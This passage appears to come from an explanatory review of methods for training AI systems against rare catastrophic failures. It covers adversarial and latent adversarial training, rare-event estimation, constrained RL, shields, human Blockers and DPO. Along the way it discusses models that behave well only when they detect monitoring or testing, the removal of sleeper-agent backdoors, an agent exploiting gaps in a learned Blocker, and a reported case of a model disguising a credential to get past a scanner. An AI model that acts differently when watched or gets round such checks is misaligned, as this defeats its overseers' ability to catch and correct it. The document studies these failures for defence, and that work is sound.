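The risk from a type of input is the probability that an input in deployment fits its description, multiplied by the probability that the model does something catastrophic when it receives such an input. Training then changes the model to reduce this product. For example, the description might be "the input proves that nobody is monitoring the model". If one input in 100,000 fits this and the model would do something catastrophic on half of them, the product is 0.000005.

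The attacker no longer has to forge the proof, but someone has to estimate the second factor without running the model on a real example. To do that, researchers would need to understand the internal workings of neural networks much better than they do now. Ziegler and colleagues list relaxed adversarial training as future work and mention one existing technique of this kind, which replaces the network with a simplified mathematical version that is easier to analyse.

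### Attacking the model from inside

Latent adversarial training, which researchers have applied to language models since 2024, is a more practical relative of this idea. The attacker leaves the input alone and alters the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. The training objective is

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*) ]

Here *f* is the first part of the network and *g* is the rest, both with parameters θ. The input is *x*, the desired output is *y*, and the loss *L* measures how far the actual output is from *y*. The attacker adds a change δ, of size at most ε, to make the loss as large as possible. Training adjusts θ so that the network still behaves well, on average over ordinary inputs.

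The camera example shows why this could work against a conditional policy. Suppose one activation is 1 when the robot sees a camera and 0 when it doesn't, and the robot enters the laboratory if the value is below 0.5. Every training trip has a camera, so the robot always waits. If the attacker can change activations by up to 0.6, it can lower this one to 0.4. The robot then enters, and training can correct it, even though nobody removed the camera or knew that it mattered. If the attacker can change activations by at most 0.4, the value never falls below 0.6, so the robot still waits and training has no failure to correct.

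In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues tested the method on image classification, text classification and text generation. It usually gave better performance on normal inputs and more resistance to new kinds of attack than ordinary adversarial training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) used attacks designed to cause specific bad behaviours, rather than just to increase the loss. Their version made language models more resistant to jailbreaks with far less computation than a strong earlier method. It also helped remove backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, which is encouraging after the *Sleeper Agents* results.

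To aim the attacker at the bad behaviour, the developers still had to know what it looked like. Choosing the limit ε is also difficult. A small limit can miss a real failure, as in the camera example, while a large one can create internal states that no real input would produce, so that training targets problems that don't exist.

### Estimating a failure without finding it

The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of a rare failure directly and then train the model to lower that estimate. Wu and Hilton tested current estimation methods on very small language models with one, two or four layers. A model "failed" when it ranked a particular token as the most likely to come next after random input text. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536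 runs, so random sampling would usually have found no failures.

One group of methods uses importance sampling to estimate how likely a model is to produce a target token. These methods change the input text to make the token more likely, then weight the results to correct for the change. This is in effect a search for failures, so training a model to lower the estimate is much the same as adversarial training.

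The other group of methods, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find a failure. The more successful version splits the network's final activations into two uncorrelated parts. For example, suppose a failure requires both parts to be unusually large, and each is large on one input in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 inputs will contain about ten where the first part is large and ten where the second is, but probably none where both are. If the two parts are independent, the failure has a probability of one in a million. The method calculates this by pairing the first part from each input with the second part from every input, which turns 10,000 real samples into 100 million artificial ones.

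Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than random sampling, but importance sampling gave more accurate estimates. Wu and Hilton are still interested in activation extrapolation because it could work when it's infeasible to search for an input that produces the output. For instance, nobody can feasibly find an input to a secure hash function that gives one specified output, but treating the function as random makes it easy to estimate how often that output occurs.

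They also suggest a way to guard against models that behave well only in training. Developers could define a very broad distribution of inputs that gives at least a tiny probability to everything the model might meet in deployment, then estimate the probability of a catastrophe under it. This would need a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model couldn't satisfy it by accident, and better estimates than activation extrapolation gives now. Recombining samples can reveal a failure whose parts have occurred separately, but if every sampled trip has a camera, recombining them can't represent a trip without one.

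Importance sampling does scale to larger models when the input is fixed and only the reply is random. Angell and colleagues, whose estimates appeared in the first section, altered a model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often. Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in a million times and the unsafe version does so once in ten. A thousand replies from the unsafe version will include about 100 harmful ones. Each is then weighted by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the harmful replies are on average 100,000 times less likely under the original model, the weighting lowers the estimate from one in ten to the correct one in a million. The estimate will be too low, though, if the original model gives some kinds of harmful reply that the unsafe version rarely gives.

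### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Jones and colleagues use the worst few queries in a small test to estimate how bad the worst query in a large deployment will be. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a thousand can look safe if a tester tries it only once.

The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise regularly with the number of queries. If *Q*(*n*) is the level that one query in *n* exceeds, then −log *Q*(*n*) roughly follows a power law, shrinking by about the same factor each time *n* is multiplied by ten. The researchers fit this relationship to the ten highest values in the test and extrapolate from it.

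As a made-up example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least *e*⁻¹⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least *e*⁻⁸. The exponent has halved, so the forecast halves it again for each further tenfold drop in frequency.

| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.02 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.14 |

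A test of 1,000 queries would most likely show no failures, but among 100,000 queries, one is forecast to produce a failure about once in every seven tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all their settings, the average error was larger, a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of harmful answers in general.

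A developer could use such forecasts to decide whether a model needs more training before release, and could use the riskiest test queries as training examples. But the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The experiments also covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, while real ones can be millions of times larger. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to that scale, but checking this directly would be extremely expensive.

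### Situations that nobody can stage

Some situations are hard to put into training in any form. A company can't easily build a convincing world in which its AI system runs a country's electricity grid and the company has lost control of the system. It can write a story about such a world, but the model may behave well in the story because it detects that it is being tested. Future events are hard to include for a similar reason. A developer can invent next year's news, but a model that can check the real news will detect that the invented news is false.

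Even where developers can build the situations, a search that stops finding failures doesn't bound the failure rate the way random sampling does. Random sampling can turn up any type of failure, with a chance that depends on how common it is, while a search mainly covers the types its method is suited to finding. Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses and an automated attacker can find only 95 of them. Once training has repaired those 95, the attacker will find no failures however long it runs, but the other five will be as common as before.

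*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how far such repairs carry over to new settings. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods against ten known problems, including deception, jailbreaks and power seeking. An agent proposed a method, trained a small language model with it for about 30 minutes, saw the results on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. The researchers hid one further benchmark for each problem from the agents.

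The hidden benchmarks differed from the visible ones in subject or format. The hidden test for prompt injection gave the model tools to use. The one for power seeking used new games from a collection of text adventures that the agents had already worked with, and the one for privacy used questions about a European data protection law. For each of the ten problems, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Another AI also invented new scenarios and held conversations of one, three or five turns with the models. The trained models scored better than the untrained ones for almost every combination of problem and conversation length. When the agents could optimise only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, so variety in the training problems seems to matter here, as it did in CoinRun.

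The researchers deliberately kept the mechanism of the failure the same. For example, they regard lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, so a hidden test of the first wouldn't include the second. They also chose only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 90 percent, so none of the problems was rare. The results are good evidence that training can reduce a common, familiar failure in unfamiliar settings, but they provide no evidence about a failure the developers haven't seen.

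Chen and colleagues say much the same about unknown and rare failures, since an automated researcher has nothing to improve without a benchmark. They suggest training a forecaster on the history of earlier models to predict which new failures the next generation will have. They also suggest estimating rare risks accurately enough for the agents to train against the estimates.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident in a model. Chen and colleagues consider their own setting comparatively safe because benchmarks chosen in advance decide whether a method works. The warning does apply to failures without a benchmark, because people or other AI systems would have to make that judgement.

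## Do constraints forbid what a penalty cannot?

If training enforces a constraint by measuring harm, the constraint has the same limitation as a penalty, because a policy that causes no harm during training satisfies it. A rule outside the learned policy that blocks an action just before it happens can stop a failure the first time it would occur. But somebody has to write a rule that covers the situation, and a sensor or a model of the environment has to detect that situation.

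### A limit on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process gives each step a cost as well as a reward. The cost measures harm, such as a breakage, and the designer sets a limit *d* on its expected total. Training then looks for the policy that solves

maximise *J*(π) subject to *J*_C(π) ≤ *d*

where *J*(π) is the expected return, as before, and *J*_C(π) is the expected total cost over an episode. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

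Reward-based training raises a single number, so it can't handle a limit directly. The standard solution combines the two quantities into one expression, the Lagrangian, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives in this form:

*L*(π, λ) = *J*(π) − λ · (*J*_C(π) − *d*)

The multiplier λ is zero or more. If a fixed policy is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so *L* is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the ordinary return. If the policy exceeds the limit, raising λ always lowers *L*, so *L* has no lower bound. The policy with the highest minimum *L* is therefore the one with the highest return within the limit.

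In practice, training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. While λ stays fixed, the term λ*d* is the same for every policy, and what remains is

Σ *P*(τ | π) · [*R*(τ) − λ · *C*(τ)]

where *C*(τ) is the total cost of trajectory τ. This is ordinary reward training with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. The algorithm then compares the measured cost with the limit and adjusts the penalty:

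λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − *d*))

Here η is a step size. The penalty grows while the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks while it stays below.

Adjusting λ can lead the parcel robot from an earlier section to a mixture of settings that no fixed penalty singles out. The robot delivers 5 parcels a day with no breakages on its careful setting, 6 with 1 breakage on normal, and 20 with 1.1 breakages on fast. The owner allows an average of one breakage a day. When λ is below about 13.6, fast scores best but exceeds this limit, so λ rises. When λ is above that, careful scores best and λ falls. The robot can end up using fast on ten days out of eleven and careful on the other, which averages exactly one breakage and about 18.6 parcels a day.

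### The limit at the laboratory door

Suppose the delivery robot's company removes the −1000 penalty from the reward. Instead, it counts how many times the robot enters an open laboratory door and sets the limit at zero.

| Policy | Return in training | Cost in training | Cost if the door is open on 1 trip in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Short-and-wait | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Short-and-enter | 10 | 0 | 0.01 |

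The door is always shut in training, so all three policies meet the limit. Short-and-enter scores 10 − λ × 0 = 10 whatever λ is, and the adjustment rule never raises λ.

Limiting something other than the average cost would not help. The earlier proof showed that each training trajectory has the same probability under short-and-wait as under short-and-enter. Their training costs therefore have the same distribution, so if one meets a limit on the worst 1 percent of trips, or on the probability of any cost at all, the other does too.

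If the door is open on some training trips, a limit of zero has an advantage over a penalty. It rules out short-and-enter however rarely the door opens, and the company doesn't have to decide how many points an experiment is worth. However, a neural network that gives every action a positive probability can't get its expected number of entries to exactly zero, so developers usually set the limit slightly above zero. If the limit is one entry in 1,000 trips and the door is open on one trip in 10,000, the robot can enter every time it finds the door open and stay within the limit.

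An adjustable penalty can also be weak when a rare failure occurs. Suppose λ starts at 1000, the limit is 0.001, η is 1000 and each batch has 100 trips. Every batch without an entry lowers λ by 1, so after 100,000 clean trips λ is zero. If the robot then enters one open door, λ rises only to 9. The method is designed to keep average harm near the limit, so this is expected, but a fixed penalty of 1000 would have discouraged that first entry far more strongly.

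### Constrained training of language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models. People compared pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

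"Safe RLHF" originally aimed for a ban, under which every answer the model might give must have a cost of zero or less. The paper describes this as hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limits the average cost instead. Harmless answers have negative costs, so they can offset a harmful one. For example, if the average must be −1 or lower, a model that gives 99 answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +50 meets the limit, because its average is −1.48.

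The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds. On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53 to 2.5 percent, and people also judged the final model more helpful. The researchers compared the adjustable penalty with seven fixed ones, ranging from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values worsened either helpfulness or harmlessness, and GPT-4 judged the results of even the moderate ones worse than those of the adjustable penalty. This is good evidence that an adjustable weight balances two common aims well. It is weak evidence about rare failures, partly because from the second round on the researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that worked to its training. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from making failures occur during training.

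The cost model scores only answers that the language model produces, and λ is adjusted based on those same answers. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to inputs that include images, estimates the current cost from a moving average of the cost model's scores, so a harmful answer that never comes up does not affect that average.

Later work has changed the type of limit and the stage at which it applies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor that requires a high-confidence guarantee instead of a limit on the average cost, and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters. This could help with prompts that never occurred in training, because a cost model can score new text as it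 is generated, but only if it scores that text accurately.

Another hope is to learn a constraint that carries over to new hazards. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) propose learning constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour. In their framework, a rule against revealing private data, for example, becomes a cost function. They tested a much simpler case, in which an agent crossed a grid of 25 squares while avoiding a danger zone. After 100 rounds of training, a second zone appeared.

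The second zone was new to the agent, but the researchers supplied new demonstrations of which moves led into it. In the basic version, the learned constraint was a table with a separate entry for each move in each square, so nothing learned about one zone could carry over to another. After the change, the agent entered danger 1.5 times per episode, compared with 2.6 times without a constraint. A version built on a small language model, DistilBERT, never entered a danger zone, but it reached the goal in only 20 percent of episodes. With a handwritten constraint, the same model reached the goal 90 percent of the time and rarely entered danger. The experiment shows that an agent can relearn a constraint from new examples, which is different from applying it to a hazard for which it has no examples.

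### Strict priority for safety

Perhaps the problem is that these methods trade safety against reward at all. A lexicographic objective instead compares policies on safety first and uses reward only to break ties. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward usually can't express this order.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms that learn such policies. One type keeps a separate table of predicted returns for each objective. In each state, it considers only the actions whose predicted safety is within a small tolerance of the best, and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Another type uses Lagrange multipliers and sets the limit to the best safety level reached so far, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance how safe a policy can be. A fixed limit of zero risk can't be met in a building where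 some risk is unavoidable.

At the laboratory door, the first type of algorithm compares the predicted safety of waiting with that of entering. If both predictions start at zero in its table and the robot never sees an open door in training, both stay at zero. The algorithm then discards neither action, and because the reward predictions also tie, it chooses at random. A neural network in place of the table would base its prediction about the open door on other situations, and a strict preference for safety wouldn't make that prediction more accurate.

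The proof that this algorithm finds the right policy assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, so the agent would have to enter the laboratory many times while learning. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms don't guarantee safety during learning.

### Shields

The company could instead put a check between the robot's policy and its wheels. Whenever the door sensor reads "open" and the policy chooses to enter, the check makes the robot wait. Short-and-enter then behaves like short-and-wait at its first open door, even though training never included one. The check also works on a robot that enters only where there is no camera, because it doesn't depend on why the policy chose to enter.

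Some dangers require action before they are visible. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a "shield", a check that plans ahead. The designer supplies a safety rule in temporal logic and a rough model of what the environment can do. An algorithm turns these into a game in which the environment chooses what happens next and the agent chooses how to respond. The algorithm finds every state from which the agent can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent within those states.

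One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. With the valve open, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and the outflow may be zero. To limit wear, the valve must stay in position for three seconds after each change. Opening it could add 6 litres before the agent can close it again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The energy a heater uses depends on how full the tank is. Within the shield's limits, a learning algorithm can still find out when to fill the tank to use the least energy.

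The game covers every event the model allows, regardless of its probability. If the model allows the laboratory door to open, the shield prevents the robot from entering, whether the door opens every day or has never opened. Expected return weights each event by its probability in training, so a penalty for entering has no effect if the door never opens in training.

The shield's guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows. The algorithm counts any event outside the model as a win for the agent, since no strategy could be expected to cover it. If the company's model assumes that laboratory doors are always shut and one opens, the algorithm treats the game as won, so the shield permits every action, including entering. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that the method's main downside is its need for some model of which actions are unsafe, and argue that this need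 is unavoidable.

They tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank. The reported times for computing a shield were about two seconds at most. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents generally learned at least as fast as unshielded ones. In one grid world, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the top score. However, these environments were simple, and the shield's model of the grid worlds was exact.

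Shields also let training penalise a failure that never happens. When the agent proposes an unsafe action, the shield can substitute a safe one while the algorithm gives the proposal a negative reward. Alshiekh and colleagues say the shield must still stay on after training, because nothing guarantees that the final policy avoids unsafe actions. If the unsafe proposal instead receives the safe action's reward, the agent has no reason to stop making it. Either way, the agent has to reach the dangerous state before it can propose the action, so the delivery robot would learn nothing about an open door from trips past a closed one.

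### What a rule against open doors covers

A rule against entering open laboratory doors is easy to test, because the company can hold the sensor in front of a thousand doors in a workshop without training any robot. If the sensor misses one open door in 1,000 and the customer's door is open on one trip in 100, even a robot that always tries to enter will ruin an experiment once in 100,000 trips, compared with once in 100 without the rule.

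This calculation assumes that the customer's doors resemble those in the workshop. If the customer has glass doors and the sensor reads glass as empty space, the check may fail every time. A check that reacts to an open door also comes too late if the robot needs two steps to stop and a door can swing open at any moment. A shield that models both the stopping time and the chance of a door opening would slow the robot before every laboratory door, open or shut.

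The rule also doesn't cover situations it leaves out, such as a laboratory with a curtain instead of a door, or a chemical spill in the corridor. The company could cover all of these by banning the short route altogether, but each trip would then earn 2 fewer points. A broad ban requires less foresight than a narrow one, but it also prevents more behaviour that would be useful.

For the coding assistant, a broad ban would mean no access to live databases. A narrower check could block any command that contains the word "delete", but it would miss a script that overwrites every record. OpenAI saw a model disguise a credential to get it past a scanner, which shows that a capable system may actively find such gaps.

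More recent work tries to reduce the need for a hand-made model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, concerns shields built from learned models of the environment. Any such shield has to assume something about situations missing from the data. If it treats unfamiliar transitions as safe, it will let the robot go in through the open door, but if it treats them as dangerous, it will also stop the robot in many harmless new situations.

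### People who block, and a network that copies them

If nobody can write the rule in advance, a person can watch and step in. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games, with two of the researchers as overseers. For about four and a half hours, the overseer watched a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent tried a catastrophic action, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A second network, the Blocker, learned to imitate these decisions and then permanently replaced the overseer.

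Real games contain no catastrophes, so the researchers chose an event in each game to treat as one. They picked events that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the overseer did not need to be good at the game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | None |
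| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Other agents were penalized for catastrophes after the human phase but were not blocked. They caused far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised agents, but never stopped completely. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain, so causing a catastrophe always left it worse off.

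The catastrophes in Pong seem to have come from the kind of forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described. After an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers stopped its learning and made it always take its most likely action, it no longer attempted any catastrophes. The Blocker prevented the damage because it stayed in place whatever the agent had forgotten. It even worked on a Pong agent that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

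Road Runner was harder. The player runs from a coyote, and agents tend to learn that dying at a certain moment lets them repeat the first level, where points are easier to earn. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. This position looked different from the others, which is presumably why the Blocker misclassified it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

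The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training examples, and the retrained version cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. But a person could recognise the coyote's approach in any corner of the screen, and so could stop a new kind of death the first time it arose, whereas the Blocker had to generalise from examples. Because dying earned points, training the agent amounted to searching for positions where the Blocker generalised badly.

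Human oversight is also slow. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time needed as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Collecting examples of failure takes longer as an agent's behavior improves. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so a person would have to watch it for 110 days to collect the same 120 examples.

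### A judge of events that never happened

Paul Christiano's *learning with catastrophes* (2016) avoids this wait by letting someone judge failures before they occur. Each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, along with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the learner can submit any transcript, including an invented one, to an oracle that judges whether it is catastrophic. It can't consult the oracle while acting in the real world, where a single catastrophe counts as immediate failure. Christiano measures an algorithm by its probability of catastrophe and by the reward it collects if there is none.

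For the delivery robot, one could simulate a trip with an open door and run the current policy on it. If the robot enters, the oracle marks the transcript as catastrophic, and the learner adds it to the training data with a reward of −1. With unlimited queries, one could repeat this for every possible environment until no catastrophic transcript remained. Christiano notes that the process must end if the learner is competent, because each failure found brings the learner closer to a policy that has no failures.

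A full search is impossible in practice because there are too many environments. If an episode has 20 steps and ten things can happen at each, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of events. Christiano therefore suggests replacing the full search with an adversary that looks for failures. This is the adversarial training described in the previous section, and he doubts that it can work on its own.

The formulation also depends on the oracle being right. A person may be able to judge a weak system, but Christiano expects a powerful system to take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge. He proposes a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training and can find out what that system knows about its own actions.

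Christiano also assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. A commenter points out that this can't be true if the oracle looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, since a meteorite could destroy the laboratory whatever the robot does. The oracle would have to judge whether the robot's decision was bad given what the robot had observed. Christiano's definition partly meets this requirement, because it counts a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible. The oracle then has to recognise a bad decision in a situation that neither it nor the robot has met before.

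## Can preference models or written principles cover events nobody has seen?

Preference models and written principles can cover unseen events in the sense that people can judge an event that has never happened and write a rule that applies to it. But the judgement changes a model's behaviour only if training uses it. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores only what the model does, so a correct judgement of an unseen event may have no effect. Training on written comparisons, reasons or documents can include events the model has never produced, but its success depends on how well the model applies what it learned from text when it acts.

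### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A reward model usually learns from choices between two answers to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two rewards into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

*P*(A preferred to B) = *e*^(*r*(A)) / (*e*^(*r*(A)) + *e*^(*r*(B)))

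For example, suppose people read two reports of a trip on which the delivery robot finds the laboratory door open. The robot waits in one report and enters in the other. If the reward model gives waiting a reward of 2 and entering a reward of −1, the formula gives a probability of about 95 percent that a person will prefer waiting. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the person chooses waiting, the loss is 0.05, compared with 0.69 if both reports had the same reward, so training increases the difference between the two rewards.

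Only the difference between the rewards matters, so 102 and 99 would give the same prediction. Comparisons are also a poor guide to how bad something is. If everybody prefers waiting, a difference of 10 fits the data almost as well as a difference of 1000. Everybody also prefers the right shoe size to the wrong one, so a reward model could easily learn similar penalties for a ruined experiment and the wrong shoe size.

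The formula doesn't require either trip to have taken place, and ReQueST relied on this when it collected labels on imagined trajectories. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) draws a related distinction between principles people form by using a particular model and noticing what it does, and "general principles", which they form from concerns about what a model might do. General principles don't depend on anybody having seen the behaviour.

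A choice doesn't reveal the reason for it, though. *Beyond Preferences* points out that one comparison can fit several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. Someone who prefers the robot that waits may want to protect experiments, or may just think robots should stop at doors. Both reasons explain the choice, but they lead to different judgments of a robot that reaches a chemical spill in an open corridor.

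### A score that training never uses

A reward model can discourage an unseen failure only if it gives the failure a low score and training changes the policy because of that score. Checking the score alone does not show that the policy has changed.

Suppose the company behind the email assistant writes several hundred comparisons in which forwarding a confidential message to everyone is the worse choice. A reward model trained on them correctly scores that action at −10. If the assistant never takes that action during reinforcement learning, the −10 has no more effect than any other penalty for an unsampled event.

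For the same reason, a wrong score does no harm until the assistant first forwards a message. If the score were +10, training would then strongly reinforce forwarding.

The company could still use the −10 by running the reward model as a filter that scores each action before it takes effect, much like the Blocker in the Atari experiments. It could also train the policy directly on the written comparisons.

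### Training on supplied pairs

Rafailov and colleagues developed a method that does this, called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the earlier formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β towards the starting model π₀. Solving that formula for the reward gives

*r*(*y*) = β · log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards. The policy can therefore take the place of the reward model. For a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, the loss is

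−log σ( β · log[π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)] − β · log[π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)] )

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). The loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, relative to the starting model.

The model doesn't have to produce either answer in a preference pair. Suppose the preferred answer is to ask the sender a question and the rejected one is to forward the message to everyone. With a separate logit for each answer, β = 1 and a step size of 1, the first update raises the logit for asking by 0.5 and lowers the logit for forwarding by 0.5.

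| Action | Before | After one DPO update |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.6 | 0.477 |
| Ask | 0.399 | 0.523 |
| Forward to everyone | 0.001 | 0.00048 |

One preference pair cuts the probability of forwarding by about half, although the assistant never forwarded anything. The logit would fall by the same 0.5 if the initial probability of forwarding had been one in a billion. With a policy gradient, it would take about a billion samples for such an action to appear once.

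This is the clearest case so far of training that discourages a failure without the failure occurring, but somebody must supply the pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that an answer missing from the data gets no preference signal. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the answers come from the starting model, so a failure that model almost never produces will almost never appear in a pair. Developers have to write such failures themselves or get them from another model.

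People who write preference pairs about unseen events also have to write the prompts. A pair about a live database can teach a coding assistant something only if its prompt describes a live database well enough. The assistant then trains on a description of a state it has never visited, so its behaviour in the real state still depends on generalisation.

### Where the probability goes

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between two answers' probabilities, so it doesn't determine how likely either answer should be. In the table, replying lost a fifth of its probability although nobody had criticised it. Both answers in a pair can become less likely while the loss improves, if the rejected one falls faster. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) explains that two policies can improve equally on the same preference objective while moving probability to quite different answers.

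Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that training a model to prefer one answer over another can shift probability to an answer that means the opposite of the preferred one. They trained small language models on a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

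Their explanation is that similar answers share most of their internal description. Training changes the model along the direction in which the two answers differ, and a third answer may lie further along it. In a simplified version, a network scores each word by multiplying one internal number by the word's position on a scale of agreement. To favour "No" over "Never", training must raise that number, which also favours "Yes". If it rises by 3, the probabilities change as follows.

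| Word | Position on the scale | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | 1% | 82% |
| No | −1 | 90% | 18% |
| Never | −2 | 9% | 0.1% |

"No" is now 200 times as likely as "Never", up from 10 times, so by the measure that DPO uses, training has gone well.

The same thing happened when the researchers trained two chat models solely to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and the rankings favoured refusals. The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70 percent of pairs both answers were refusals, and training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent.

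Filtering the training data largely solved the problem. Razin and colleagues scored how similar the two answers in each pair were inside the model, and refusal rates rose when they kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the least similar answers. Adding a term that directly raises the preferred answer's probability also prevented the fall, but helped less. They don't claim the problem is universal and note that developers have used DPO successfully in many other settings. The practical lesson is to pair a rare failure with a clearly different answer.

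Probability can also move to answers that don't appear in the preference data. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give an example with three possible answers. The starting model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero, and the data contains one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. The DPO loss is as low as possible whenever the second answer has probability zero, so a policy can minimize it by giving the first answer 0.1 and the unjudged third answer 0.9.

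*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) disputes this example. It proves that if an answer is missing from the data and has probability zero under the starting model, DPO training leaves it at zero. The two claims are compatible, because Xu and colleagues describe what the loss permits, while the later paper describes what training reaches. But a language model rarely gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the proof offers little protection in practice. In a small experiment by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one unjudged answer from 0.11 to 0.23. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected answers in a language model fell steadily during DPO training, so other answers must have become more likely.

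Xu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with a reward model handles unintended answers better than DPO does. If such an answer becomes common, the policy begins to sample it, and the reward model and the KL penalty can then make it less likely. But reinforcement learning can't act on a failure that the policy never samples. DPO can suppress such a failure, though it doesn't detect what replaces it, so a developer could reasonably use both methods.

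### An accurate reward model and a bad policy

Reinforcement learning depends on the reward model being right about the answers that the policy moves towards. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when low training error guarantees this. They measure a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst, and the reward model by its average error over the training data, as a fraction of the range of true rewards.

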